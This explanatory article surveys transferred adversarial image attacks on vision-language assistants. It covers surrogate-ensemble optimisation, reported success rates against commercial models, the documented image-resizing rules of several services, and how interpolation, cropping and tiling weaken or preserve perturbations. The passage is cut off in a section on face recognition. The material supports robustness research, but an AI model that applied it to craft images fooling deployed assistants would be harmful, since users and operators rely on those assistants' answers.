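# Do transferred adversarial image perturbations survive the preprocessing of deployed AI assistants?

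## What is a transferred perturbation, and what would it mean for it to survive?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. People usually notice nothing different in the altered image, or at most a little noise. Researchers have studied these perturbations in image classifiers since about 2013, and more recently in vision-language models, which AI assistants use to process pictures along with text. The best-known assistants run on closed models, so an attacker cannot compute a perturbation on them directly. The attacker instead computes it on public models and relies on it carrying over to the closed ones, which it often does. But a service processes an uploaded picture before passing it to the model. It may resize, crop, split or compress the picture, and these changes may damage a perturbation that would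 otherwise fool the model.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original image x and uploads x + δ. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and the budget ε is the most that δ may change any one of them. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used a budget of 8, often written 8/255, which lets each value rise or fall by about 3% of the full range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, mostly allowed 16. The perturbation may change every value by up to ε, and an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The arrangement of the changes matters far more than their size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that models misclassify adversarial images much more often than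 images with random noise of larger magnitude.

An attacker who has a model's weights can find an effective perturbation using the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value moves the output toward the answer the attacker wants. The attacker changes each value by one small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Zhao and colleagues took 100 steps, and Li and colleagues took 300.

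An attacker can't get gradients from a closed assistant, so they compute δ on a public model, called the surrogate, and show the perturbed image to the target, the model that δ is meant to fool (much of the literature says "victim"). The perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one used to compute it. An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack from Zhao and colleagues, the captioning model BLIP-2 describes a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car, because the attackers had chosen a sketch of a Porsche as the goal.

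### From pixels to an embedding

Most of the surrogates in this literature are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced for image recognition in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. With P = 16, a 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches, each holding 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. The layers that follow let all the tokens exchange information, and the final state of the class token serves as a summary of the whole image, called its embedding.

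Embeddings are useful to an attacker because some public encoders put pictures and sentences in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the usual example, CLIP, by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how nearly they point in the same direction, and it is high when a caption fits a picture. If the attacker can turn the embedding of a cat photograph toward that of a sports car, other models that learned similar features may also identify the photograph as a sports car.

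The standard attack states this as an optimisation problem. Let f₁, …, fₘ be the image encoders of m surrogates and t an image of whatever the attacker wants the target to report. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(t) ), with every pixel change at most ε.

The attacker can target a sentence instead of a picture by replacing fⱼ(t) with the sentence's embedding from the matching text encoder. Averaging over several surrogates is meant to favour features that the models share over the quirks of any one of them. When Li and colleagues removed the ensemble, their success rates fell by about 40%. The embedding in the formula is usually a single summary of the whole image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) argues that this choice causes some of the weak transfer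 to closed models, and proposes matching groups of patch tokens as well as the summary.

A high score on this objective does not guarantee transfer. Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of goal, a sentence and a generated picture of what the sentence describes. On one surrogate, a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, aiming at the sentence raised the similarity between image and sentence from 0.142 to 0.570, while aiming at the picture raised it only to 0.302. Against BLIP, another captioning model, aiming at the picture worked better. The similarity between the model's answer and the wanted sentence was 0.450 for clean images, 0.483 for perturbations aimed at the sentence and 0.755 for those aimed at the picture. Zhao and colleagues interpreted this as δ overfitting to the surrogate. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the variant of their attack with the highest similarity between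 the two whole images had the lowest success on commercial models.

The usual measure of transfer is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images for which the target's output counts as a success. Studies define success differently, and the definition can change the rate substantially. Li and colleagues' perturbations scored 95% on GPT-4o when a language model judged whether the assistant's captions of the perturbed image and the goal image were similar. They scored 82% when the caption of the perturbed image had to match at least one of the goal image's keywords, 54% when it had to match over half, and 13% when it had to match all of them.

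### The gap that preprocessing opens

The formula above treats x + δ as the thing that the target's encoder receives. In a deployed service it is not. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, described a prediction service as three functions in a row (a preprocessor, a network and a postprocessor that formats the answer) and remarked that earlier work on such attacks typically left the preprocessor out. The attacker in their model knows neither the image size that the network takes nor the method of resizing. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, write π for everything that happens to the image before the encoder cuts it into patches. With F for the surrogates and G for the target's own encoder and language model, the mismatch is short to state:

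the attacker optimises F(x + δ), but the assistant computes G(π(x + δ)).

So an attack can fail because G differs from F, or because π changed δ, and nothing prevents both from happening at once.

An attack can fail just because the target model differs from the one it was computed on. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels before testing, so preprocessing cannot explain the gaps between their models. A basic iterative attack with a budget of 16/255, computed on a convolutional network called ResNet-50, fooled that network on 99.6% of images but a vision transformer on only 7.5%. A better way of computing the gradient, with the same budget and preprocessing, raised the vision transformer's rate to 46.3%.

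Preprocessing can weaken an attack by a comparable amount even when the model stays the same. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked one image classifier with and without a preprocessing step such as resizing or compression. With preprocessing, the average distortion that a standard attack needed rose from 3.7 to 28.5. Their attacks query the target repeatedly and use no surrogate, so the sevenfold figure does not apply directly to transferred perturbations. But the result shows that an attack can become much less effective when it ignores preprocessing, which every real service uses.

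For transferred perturbations, the mismatch often begins with image size. The three CLIP surrogates in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) all take 224 × 224 pixel images, a common choice. Suppose a target enlarges such an image to 448 × 448 pixels, and both models use 16-pixel patches. The target's encoder then divides the image into 784 patches instead of the surrogate's 196, so each patch covers a quarter as much of the picture. Resizing also replaces the attacker's pixel values with interpolated ones. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch the preprocessing gap and argue that it makes transfer poor or unpredictable, because resizing distorts the fine patterns in δ.

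With open models, a researcher can separate the effect of preprocessing from the effect of changing the model. Running the surrogate on the processed image, F(π(x + δ)), shows how much preprocessing weakens the perturbation when the model stays the same, and running the target's encoder on the unprocessed image, G(x + δ), shows how much the change of model weakens it. With a closed assistant, the researcher can see only the combined outcome. Li and colleagues' attack scored 95% on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5, but those scores alone don't show whether Claude's encoder or its preprocessing explains the lower result.

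### Two senses of survival

When people say that a perturbation "survives" preprocessing, they may mean that much of δ remains in the image, or that the image still produces the wrong answer.

For the pixels, the natural quantity is the difference between the processed images with and without the perturbation,

δ′ = π(x + δ) − π(x).

If δ′ is close to zero, the encoder receives almost the same picture with or without the perturbation, and the attacker's perturbation budget is wasted. This can happen easily because, as Sitawarin and colleagues stress, most preprocessors map many different inputs to the same output.

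How much of δ remains depends heavily on its spatial frequency, which is how quickly its pixel values change across the image. Fine noise, like the grain in a dark photograph, has high frequency, while broad shading, like a soft shadow across half the picture, has low frequency. Two perturbations can use the same full budget of 8 on every pixel and still respond differently when the image is shrunk to half its width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. A checkerboard that raises every other pixel by 8 and lowers the rest by 8 disappears, because the changes in each block cancel. A perturbation that raises the left half of the image by 8 and lowers the right half by 8 keeps its full strength.

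Real perturbations mix the two. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations for ordinarily trained classifiers are more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are. It also found that removing the high frequencies did not make a model robust, because the model was vulnerable at nearly every frequency except perhaps the very lowest. The surrogate also has some effect on the mix. In the images Li and colleagues show, surrogates with 14- or 16-pixel patches gave perturbations with finer detail, while one with 32-pixel patches preserved more of the overall structure.

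To measure whether an attack's effect on a model's answer survives a transformation, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate. Among images that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, it is the share that the model classifies correctly after the perturbed version is transformed. One minus this rate is the share of attacks whose effect survives. The model is the same before and after, so the rate isolates the effect of the transformation. It is a weak test of survival because any wrong label counts, whereas a targeted attack would also need the particular wrong answer to persist.

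In their experiments, a perturbation could survive in the first sense but not the second. Adding the same constant to every pixel, which brightens an image, leaves δ′ equal to δ unless values hit the limits of 0 or 255. Adding the same pattern of random noise to both the clean and the perturbed image also leaves δ′ equal to δ. By the first sense, the perturbation fully survives both operations. Yet changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the attacks for two of the three methods tested and fewer than 20% for the third, while noise, blur and JPEG compression destroyed more. Destruction rates across that second group reached 80% to 90% for iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods tune pixel values to one another so finely that a slight disturbance spoils the effect.

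The same experiments included printing the images and photographing the prints with a phone, at a perturbation budget of 16. This undid 12.5% of the successes of a method that takes a single large gradient step, and 72.2% of those of an iterative method that aims at the least likely class. The iterative method was much stronger on the original files, where the classifier was right on 1% of images, against 36.3% for the single-step method. It was weaker on the photographs, where the classifier was right on 60%, against 36.4%. Neither method's perturbations were optimised to survive being photographed. Later methods do this by optimising over random transformations.

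Preprocessing that removes part of δ may remove a larger or smaller share of its effect. When Li and colleagues cut the budget from 16 to 8, their success rate fell from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5. The comparison with preprocessing is loose, because they computed new perturbations for the smaller budget, which favors the attacker more than weakening finished ones. But it suggests that a pipeline that halved a perturbation's strength might barely lower the success rate on a target that the attack fools by a wide margin, and stop nearly every attack on a target that it fools only narrowly.

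## What do assistants do to an uploaded image?

Before an uploaded image reaches the encoder, the service decodes the file into pixel values, converts them to the colour format the encoder expects, resizes the picture if it breaks a size limit, and cuts it into patches or tiles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe parts of this process in their developer documentation, which they write mainly to help customers predict costs and locate objects in images. They therefore cover image sizes in detail but leave out much that matters to an attack. For instance, none of their image guides names the interpolation method the service uses to shrink a picture. Unless another date is given, the rules in this section are those online in early December 2026.

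### Decoding and colour

OpenAI's API accepts PNG, JPEG, WebP and non-animated GIF files, with up to 1,500 images and 512 MB in total per request. Anthropic's *Vision* lists the same four file types and a limit of 10 MB and 8,000 pixels per side for each image. The service reads only the first frame of an animation. Google's *Image understanding* lists PNG, JPEG and WebP, as well as HEIC and HEIF, which are common on phones.

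Vision encoders normally read three numbers per pixel, but a file may hold more or fewer. A greyscale image has one, and a PNG or WebP file can have a fourth, called alpha, which records how transparent each pixel is. A service has to drop the alpha values or blend the picture with some background colour, and the two choices can produce different pictures from the same file. None of the three companies covers this in its image guides. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* comes closest, mentioning in passing that "format conversion, and orientation correction proceed as usual". Orientation correction presumably means turning phone photographs upright, since phones often store them sideways with a note of how far to rotate them. Anthropic does not explain what the format conversion involves, so it is unclear whether the service ever recompresses an image.

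### Patches and size limits

OpenAI's recent models cover an image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Patches may stick out past the edge, so an image of W × H pixels needs

⌈W/32⌉ × ⌈H/32⌉ patches,

where the brackets mean rounding up. How far the service shrinks the image first depends on the model and on a "detail" setting that the developer chooses. The newest model in OpenAI's sizing table is GPT-6 Astra. For this model, "low" fits the image within 512 × 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches, and "original" keeps the image's own size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. The API rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches. A developer who leaves the setting alone gets the sizing of "original".

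OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 × 6000 image. At 32 pixels per patch, each side needs 188 patches, for a total of 35,344, so the API rejects the image at "original" detail. At "high" detail, the service shrinks the image to fit a budget of 2,500 patches. The result is 1600 × 1600 pixels (50 × 50 patches), about 7% of the original pixel count.

The calculator's example is for GPT-5.6, but GPT-6 Astra would also refuse the image at its default setting. Older models would shrink it at theirs, even when the setting has the same name. GPT-5.5 allows 10,000 patches at "original", so it would shrink the image to 3200 × 3200 pixels. GPT-5.4 defaults to "high" and would shrink it to 1600 × 1600.

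The documented rules for a single model can change too. OpenAI's *Images and vision*, an earlier edition of the guide in which GPT-5.5 heads the sizing table, gave GPT-5.2 a budget of 1,536 patches at "high". Under that rule, a 2048 × 2048 image shrinks to 1248 × 1248. The current guide gives GPT-5.2 a budget of 6,144 patches, so the same image keeps its size. OpenAI may have changed the service or only corrected the guide. In a thread on its developer forum, *Documentation /docs/guides/images-vision*, users complained of undocumented resizing and of bills that did not match the published formulas. An experimenter therefore can't rely entirely on the guide from the day of the experiment, let alone a later one, to know what a model received.

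GPT-4o, the target in many published attacks, follows an older rule based on tiles. As OpenAI now describes it, the service first shrinks the image to fit within 2048 × 2048 pixels. If the shortest side still exceeds 768 pixels, the service shrinks the image again to bring that side to 768. It then counts the 512-pixel squares needed to cover the image. A 1024 × 1024 image becomes 768 × 768 and needs four squares. OpenAI charges 170 tokens for each square and 85 for the whole image, 765 in all.

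The 85 extra tokens probably represent a small overview of the whole picture. OpenAI charges only these tokens for GPT-4o at "low" detail, and the earlier guide says that this setting gives the model a 512 × 512 version. A forum post, *Using the Vision API*, also describes "low" as a reduced image without the tiles. OpenAI does not explicitly say that the overview accompanies the tiles at "high", so its presence there is an inference from prices. For a 1024 × 1024 upload, GPT-4o would receive four tiles cut from a 768-pixel copy and perhaps a 512-pixel copy, while GPT-6 Astra would receive the original pixels in 1,024 patches.

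Anthropic divides images into 28-pixel patches, which it calls visual tokens, and limits both the length of an image's longer side and the number of patches. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 of each for the rest. The service scales an image that exceeds either limit to the largest size that satisfies both, keeping its proportions. The patch limit is usually the stricter one. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot needs 2,691 patches, so an older Claude model receives it at 1456 × 819, while a newer one receives it at full size. Even an image with both sides under the pixel limit can be scaled down. In Anthropic's example, a scanned page of 1075 × 1520 pixels needs 2,145 patches, so an older model receives it at 924 × 1307.

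After any resizing, Anthropic adds blank padding to the right and bottom edges until each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, without changing the picture's own pixel values. A developer can also have the API return an error instead of shrinking an image, so a researcher can rule out shrinking in a test.

These rules affect three square images as follows. The sizes are after resizing and before padding, and the GPT-4o row assumes "high" detail.

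| Model and setting | 224 × 224 | 1024 × 1024 | 6000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" (default) | unchanged, 49 patches | unchanged, 1,024 patches | rejected |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | unchanged, 49 patches | unchanged, 1,024 patches | 1600 × 1600, 2,500 patches |
| GPT-4o, current description | unchanged, 1 tile | 768 × 768, 4 tiles | 768 × 768, 4 tiles |
| Claude 4.7 and later | unchanged, 64 patches | unchanged, 1,369 patches | 1932 × 1932, 4,761 patches |
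| Older Claude models | unchanged, 64 patches | unchanged, 1,369 patches | 1092 × 1092, 1,521 patches |

Google's Gemini models have no row because Google documents image sizes in tokens rather than pixels. Google's *Media resolution* lists about 280 tokens per image for Gemini 4 and Gemini 3 at the "low" setting, 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" and 2,240 at "ultra high". The default is 1,120. Google doesn't publish a patch size for these models or a formula that converts an image's dimensions into the size the encoder receives.

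Earlier Gemini models tiled large images by a method called Pan and Scan. Google Cloud's *Image understanding* explains that Gemini 3 replaced it with a variable sequence length, so the number of tokens can vary from image to image. Google's developer page still gives a tiling rule, which probably applies to the older models, though the page doesn't name them. Under that rule, an image uses 258 tokens if neither side exceeds 384 pixels, and the service cuts anything larger into 768 × 768 pixel tiles that use 258 tokens each. The service sets the size of the pieces by dividing the image's shorter side by 1.5. In Google's example, a 960 × 540 image gives a piece size of 360 pixels and a grid of 3 × 2 tiles. A 360-pixel piece can fill a 768-pixel tile only if the service enlarges it about twofold, though Google does not mention any enlargement.

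### Fixed and dynamic pipelines in open models

Anyone can read the preprocessing code of open models. The simplest design is a fixed pipeline, which resizes every image to one size. LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant that many attack studies use, pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, its open Gemma 3 models work at 896 × 896, with Pan and Scan as an option for larger images. A fixed pipeline also enlarges small images, so Gemma 3 would stretch a 224-pixel image to four times its width and height.

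A dynamic pipeline keeps each image near its original size, within limits. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels and makes larger changes only if the total number of pixels is too high or too low. A 224 × 224 image passes through unaltered because 224 is a multiple of 28. Qwen2-VL stretches a 299 × 299 image to 308 × 308, recomputing all its pixel values. Anthropic's service also brings that image to 308 × 308, but it adds nine blank pixels to each of two edges instead, so the final dimensions alone don't show whether a service stretched or padded an image.

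Qwen2-VL's encoder cuts the image into 14-pixel patches and then merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, so a token covers 28 × 28 pixels. Closed assistants may do something similar. The 32 pixels in OpenAI's price formula and the 28 in Anthropic's might be the width of the area one token covers, and the encoder's patches could be smaller. Hu and colleagues try to infer such hidden settings from a model's answers.

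Tiled models combine the two designs by pairing an encoder of fixed input size with a variable number of tiles. InternVL, an open model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, resizes the image to fill a grid of 448-pixel tiles whose shape roughly matches the image's. If there is more than one tile, it adds a 448-pixel thumbnail of the whole image. With the usual limit of 12 tiles, its published code enlarges a 1024 × 1024 image to 1344 × 1344 and cuts it into nine tiles, while GPT-4o shrinks the same image to 768 × 768. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, works similarly, using 336-pixel tiles and a reduced copy of the whole image.

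Gemma has moved from a fixed to a dynamic design. In Gemma 4, the user chooses a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, which determines how far the model resizes the image. The three largest budgets match Gemini's "low", "medium" and "high" settings. The closed Gemini models may therefore size images similarly, but Google has not confirmed this.

### Small research images

Researchers often compute perturbations on images 224 or 299 pixels wide because those are the input sizes of common CLIP encoders and the Inception v3 classifier, respectively. The documented thresholds for shrinking an image are well above both sizes. GPT-6 Astra shrinks a square image at "high" detail only if it exceeds 1,600 pixels a side, and an older Claude model does so only above 1,092. Even at "low" detail, GPT-6 Astra does not shrink images of up to 512 pixels.

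According to their current documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic don't enlarge small images, unlike fixed pipelines. OpenAI's calculator includes the note "OpenAI: Smaller images are not enlarged", and the sizing rules for its general-purpose vision models are consistent with this. Anthropic lists a 200 × 200 image as "not resized", and its published code returns the dimensions of any image within the limits unchanged. So if a researcher sends a 224-pixel PNG file without transparency to GPT-6 Astra or a current Claude model through the API, no documented step alters its pixel values. If an attack using such an image fails, shrinking can't explain the failure, although an undocumented step might.

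The grid of patches can still differ from the surrogate's. For a 224 × 224 image, OpenAI's formula gives 49 patches and Anthropic's gives 64, while a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches uses 196. A CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches also uses 49, but its grid would differ from OpenAI's if OpenAI's encoder uses smaller patches internally.

The record is less clear for GPT-4o, which many studies attacked. Under the current guide, the service shrinks an image's shortest side to 768 pixels only if it is longer than that. In the earlier edition, OpenAI left out this condition and described the step as "Scale so that the image's shortest side is 768px long". Taken literally, this enlarges a 224-pixel image by a factor of 3.4, so the image would fill four tiles instead of one and use 765 tokens instead of 255. OpenAI may have meant the current rule but worded it loosely. If not, some of the published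 experiments on GPT-4o tested perturbations that the service had first stretched to more than three times their width. Token counts saved from those experiments could help show whether the service enlarged the images.

Google does not make clear whether Gemini enlarges small images. It describes its token figures both as maximums and as approximate counts. If a 224-pixel image took up about 1,120 tokens, each token would cover a square less than 7 pixels wide, which would be hard to explain unless the service had enlarged the image. If the figures are only maximums, the service could leave the image at its original size.

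Small images may also be unusual inputs for the models. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, and its help page for the chat app recommends 1000 × 1000 or larger. A 224-pixel test image is just above the 200-pixel threshold and much smaller than an ordinary phone photo or screenshot. Results on such images may not carry over to the pictures people usually upload, which the service is more likely to shrink.

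### Chat apps and other intermediaries

An assistant's app adds another layer of software between the user's file and the model, and the companies document this layer much less fully than the API. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists PNG, JPEG and non-animated GIF files of up to 20 MB and states that "images are resized before analysis", but it gives no dimensions and mentions no exception for small images. For Claude's app, even the size limit is uncertain, because Anthropic's developer page gives 10 MB per image and its help page gives 30 MB.

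Two users have reported that ChatGPT shrinks uploaded images. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Observed mismatch between ChatGPT image-editing UI and full-frame regeneration behavior*, one user uploaded a 2048 × 2048 PNG of 5.58 MB and found that the copy the assistant could open was a 1536 × 1536 JPEG of about 0.42 MB. The user also saw only about 300 KB of network traffic when uploading a large image, which suggests that the app had compressed it before sending it. This is a single unconfirmed report about an image-editing session, and the copy the assistant can open may differ from the one its encoder receives. The other user, in *File Uploads via “+” Are Sending Low-Resolution Thumbnails Instead of Original Files*, complained that ChatGPT had begun to receive thumbnails too coarse for reading documents or QR codes, but gave no measurements.

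Other companies' software can add its own preprocessing steps. Cursor, a programming tool, passes images to language models. In the Cursor forum thread *The Chat is compressing image attachments*, one participant tested a screenshot of about 3066 × 28,800 pixels, and the model received it at roughly 276 × 2600. Companies that host open models also limit image size. Cerebras' *image inputs* lists a maximum of 1,344 × 1,344 pixels for the open model Kimi K3 in its current dedicated service, though configurations can vary. Two people who use the same model through different companies may therefore get different preprocessing, so a test result is specific to the service as well as the model.

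Small research images apparently go through the API without preprocessing, but ChatGPT's app might alter them if it converts PNG files to JPEG. JPEG compression changes pixel values even when the image keeps its size. However, the one measured upload was 2048 pixels wide, and the app may not convert small files.

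## What do resizing, cropping and tiling do to a perturbation?

Software shrinks an image by computing each new pixel as a weighted average of old pixels near the same spot. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks the calculation into four steps. The software works out where the new pixel's centre falls in the old image, collects the old pixels around that point, weights each one by its distance from the point, and adds up the results. When the width and height shrink by a factor r, the centre of new pixel n, counting from zero, falls at position

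rn + (r − 1)/2

along the old row or column. This amounts to averaging followed by sampling. The weights blur the old image, and the software keeps the blurred values only at these positions.

The weights depend on position, not on what the picture shows, so π(x + δ) − π(x) = π(δ), apart from rounding and pixels that hit 0 or 255. The difference that reaches the encoder is the shrunken perturbation, whatever the image.

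Halving the image's width and height erases the one-pixel checkerboard of ±8 from the earlier example, because each new pixel averages a two-by-two group of old ones in which the changes cancel. A checkerboard with wider squares survives more halvings. If the squares are four pixels wide, each two-by-two group lies inside a single square, so its average change is still 8 or −8. The first halving therefore leaves two-pixel squares at ±8, the second leaves one-pixel squares at ±8, and the third erases them.

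### Interpolation and aliasing

Interpolation methods differ in which old pixels they use and how they weight them. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel. Area interpolation averages the old pixels that the new pixel covers. Without anti-aliasing, bilinear interpolation blends the four pixels around the point, and bicubic interpolation blends 16, some with small negative weights that sharpen edges. Anti-aliasing widens both blends in proportion to r, so they include more old pixels when the image shrinks more.

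Applying Shocher's formula to the ±8 checkerboards, with one common choice of bicubic weights, gives these results:

| Method | One-pixel squares, half size | Four-pixel squares, half size | One-pixel squares, one-third size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | all +8 or all −8 | ±8 | ±8 |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 0 | ±8 | ±8 |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 0 | ±10.1 | ±8 |
| Area | 0 | ±8 | ±0.9 |
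| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 0 | ±4.5 | ±0.1 |
| Bicubic, anti-aliased | 0 | ±6.3 | under ±0.01 |

The last column shows why anti-aliasing matters. At one-third size, each new pixel's centre falls exactly on an old pixel. Without anti-aliasing, the bilinear and bicubic methods give that old pixel all the weight, so they simply copy every third pixel. The copied pixels still alternate between +8 and −8, so the result is a full-strength checkerboard whose squares are each three old pixels wide.

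This effect is called aliasing. When the samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, the pattern reappears as a coarser one. This can happen to any pattern that repeats more often than once every two new pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing aliases even at half size, where it turns the checkerboard into a uniform brightening or darkening, depending on how the software rounds. In an example from *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), it turned a finely patterned 6 × 6 image entirely black in the Pillow library and entirely white in OpenCV.

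Libraries also differ in whether they anti-alias. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) found that TensorFlow and OpenCV left anti-aliasing off by default, while scikit-image turned it on. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that Pillow anti-aliases consistently across its filters. These defaults may have changed since. The assistants' image guides don't name an interpolation method, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a service would erase the fine part of a perturbation or alias it.

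Real perturbations are less regular than checkerboards. If the sign of the change varied randomly from pixel to pixel, averaging two-by-two groups would cut a typical change of 16 to 8, and averaging four-by-four groups would cut it to 4. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, measured adversarial perturbations on 512 photographs and found that their values looked more like Gaussian noise with each round of averaging. They argue that averaging smooths the perturbation out.

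*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such losses would reduce an attack's success. At budgets of 16, 8 and 4, it reports success rates for Li and colleagues' attack of 96%, 63% and 18% on GPT-5, 81%, 45% and 10% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 9%, 4% and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. As in the earlier comparison of budgets, the attack computed each smaller perturbation afresh, so one that resizing had weakened to the same strength would probably do worse.

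However, a perturbation rarely disappears completely. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied the exact integer arithmetic that image libraries use and looked for patterns that shrink to exactly zero. When anti-aliased bicubic interpolation halves an image's size, a pattern that changes neighbouring columns by 1, −3, 3 and −1 vanishes, as does any multiple of it. When the image shrinks by a factor of 1.5, a vanishing pattern would need to change a pixel by more than five billion, but the largest possible change is 255. Ordinary uploads seldom shrink by a whole-number factor, so some of the perturbation usually remains, at least before the software rounds the result.

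A perturbation can still be effective after resizing if the attacker concentrates its strength in patterns that resizing preserves. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes tests that shrank and re-enlarged each image before classifying it. Perturbations computed without this step fooled the classifier less often, but those confined to patterns that survive it were as effective as ordinary perturbations had been on the unprotected classifier.

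### Enlarging

Enlarging an image uses the same weighted sums, but the new pixels lie closer together than the old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation repeats pixels, so a one-pixel checkerboard doubled in size becomes a two-pixel checkerboard at ±8. Bilinear interpolation blends each pixel with neighbours of the opposite sign, which reduces the checkerboard to ±2, while bicubic interpolation reduces it to about ±3.8. Four-pixel squares keep their full strength except along their edges.

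So enlarging an image can weaken a perturbation's finest details, even though it adds pixels. It also spreads each detail over more of the encoder's patches, as when an image is enlarged from 224 to 448 pixels, so the target may process a detail differently even if interpolation barely changed it.

Enlarging an image doesn't necessarily destroy information, and a later step may undo the enlargement. If software copies each pixel into a square block and later averages each block, it recovers the original exactly. But Shocher shows that doubling and then halving an image with common bicubic resizing doesn't return the original, and that halving twice generally gives a different result from reducing to a quarter in one step. So when an app resizes a picture before the service does, knowing the final size isn't enough to determine how δ changed.

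### Cropping and the patch grid

Cropping discards the part of δ outside the crop and can shift the rest relative to the patch grid, which normally starts at the image's top-left corner. If an encoder uses 16-pixel patches, removing 16 columns from the left moves the remaining patches one place left without changing their pixels, but removing a single column makes every patch lose its leftmost column and gain one from the neighbour on its right.

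A shift also changes how a later resize groups the pixels. Suppose a perturbation is a checkerboard of 2×2-pixel squares that alternate between +8 and −8. Halving the image with area interpolation averages each 2×2 block of pixels, which preserves the pattern if the blocks line up with the squares. If one column is removed first, every block contains equal amounts of +8 and −8, so the perturbation averages to zero.

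*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) measured how much an attack depends on its alignment with a vision transformer's patch grid. The study replaced one 16 × 16 pixel square of an image with an adversarial pattern that exactly filled one patch. The pattern could take any pixel values, so it was often visible. It fooled a small transformer, DeiT-tiny, on 63% of images. When the finished pattern was moved by one pixel, it fooled the model on only 2% to 3%. When it was moved by 16 pixels, so that it filled the next patch, it fooled the model on 28% to 29%. The larger move weakened the attack less because it kept the pattern aligned with the grid.

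Misalignment is much less of an obstacle if the attacker optimises for it. On the larger DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues' pattern succeeded on 61.5% of images when it filled a patch. When they placed it at random, usually across several patches, and optimised it there, it still succeeded on 47.9%. Moving an aligned pattern by one pixel after optimisation cut its success rate to about 0.3%. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports that patterns across the corners of four patches disturbed an ordinary DeiT-small less than aligned ones did, but both kinds reduced its accuracy to zero. So most of the drop in the one-pixel test came from moving the pattern after optimisation rather than from misalignment itself.

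A transferred perturbation should depend less on any one patch grid, because it covers the whole image and attackers often compute it on several surrogates with different patch sizes. There is little direct evidence on this. *RAID* (2025), which tested detectors for AI-generated images, reports that a random left-right flip changed the success of whole-image perturbations with a budget of 16 by at most 7.9 percentage points, but a flip can leave the boundaries between patches where they were. Random 64 × 64 crops reduced success to between 8% and 44%, depending on the detector. They also removed most of the picture, so the drop could come from lost perturbation, lost content or misalignment.

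OpenAI's and Anthropic's documented rules don't include cropping. Hu and colleagues also assume that assistants don't crop, and note that a researcher can check by placing markers near an image's borders. Padding may still shift a picture across the grid if it is added on the left or top. Anthropic pads on the right and bottom, which leaves the start of the grid in place.

### The same face-recognition model with different preprocessing

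The clearest test of preprocessing with the model held constant comes from face recognition. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) computed perturbations using the model ArcFace and tested them against the same model. Before a photograph reaches ArcFace, a separate program finds the face, and the system crops the picture around it and resizes the crop. The attacker wants the system to stop matching the altered photograph to other pictures of the same person.

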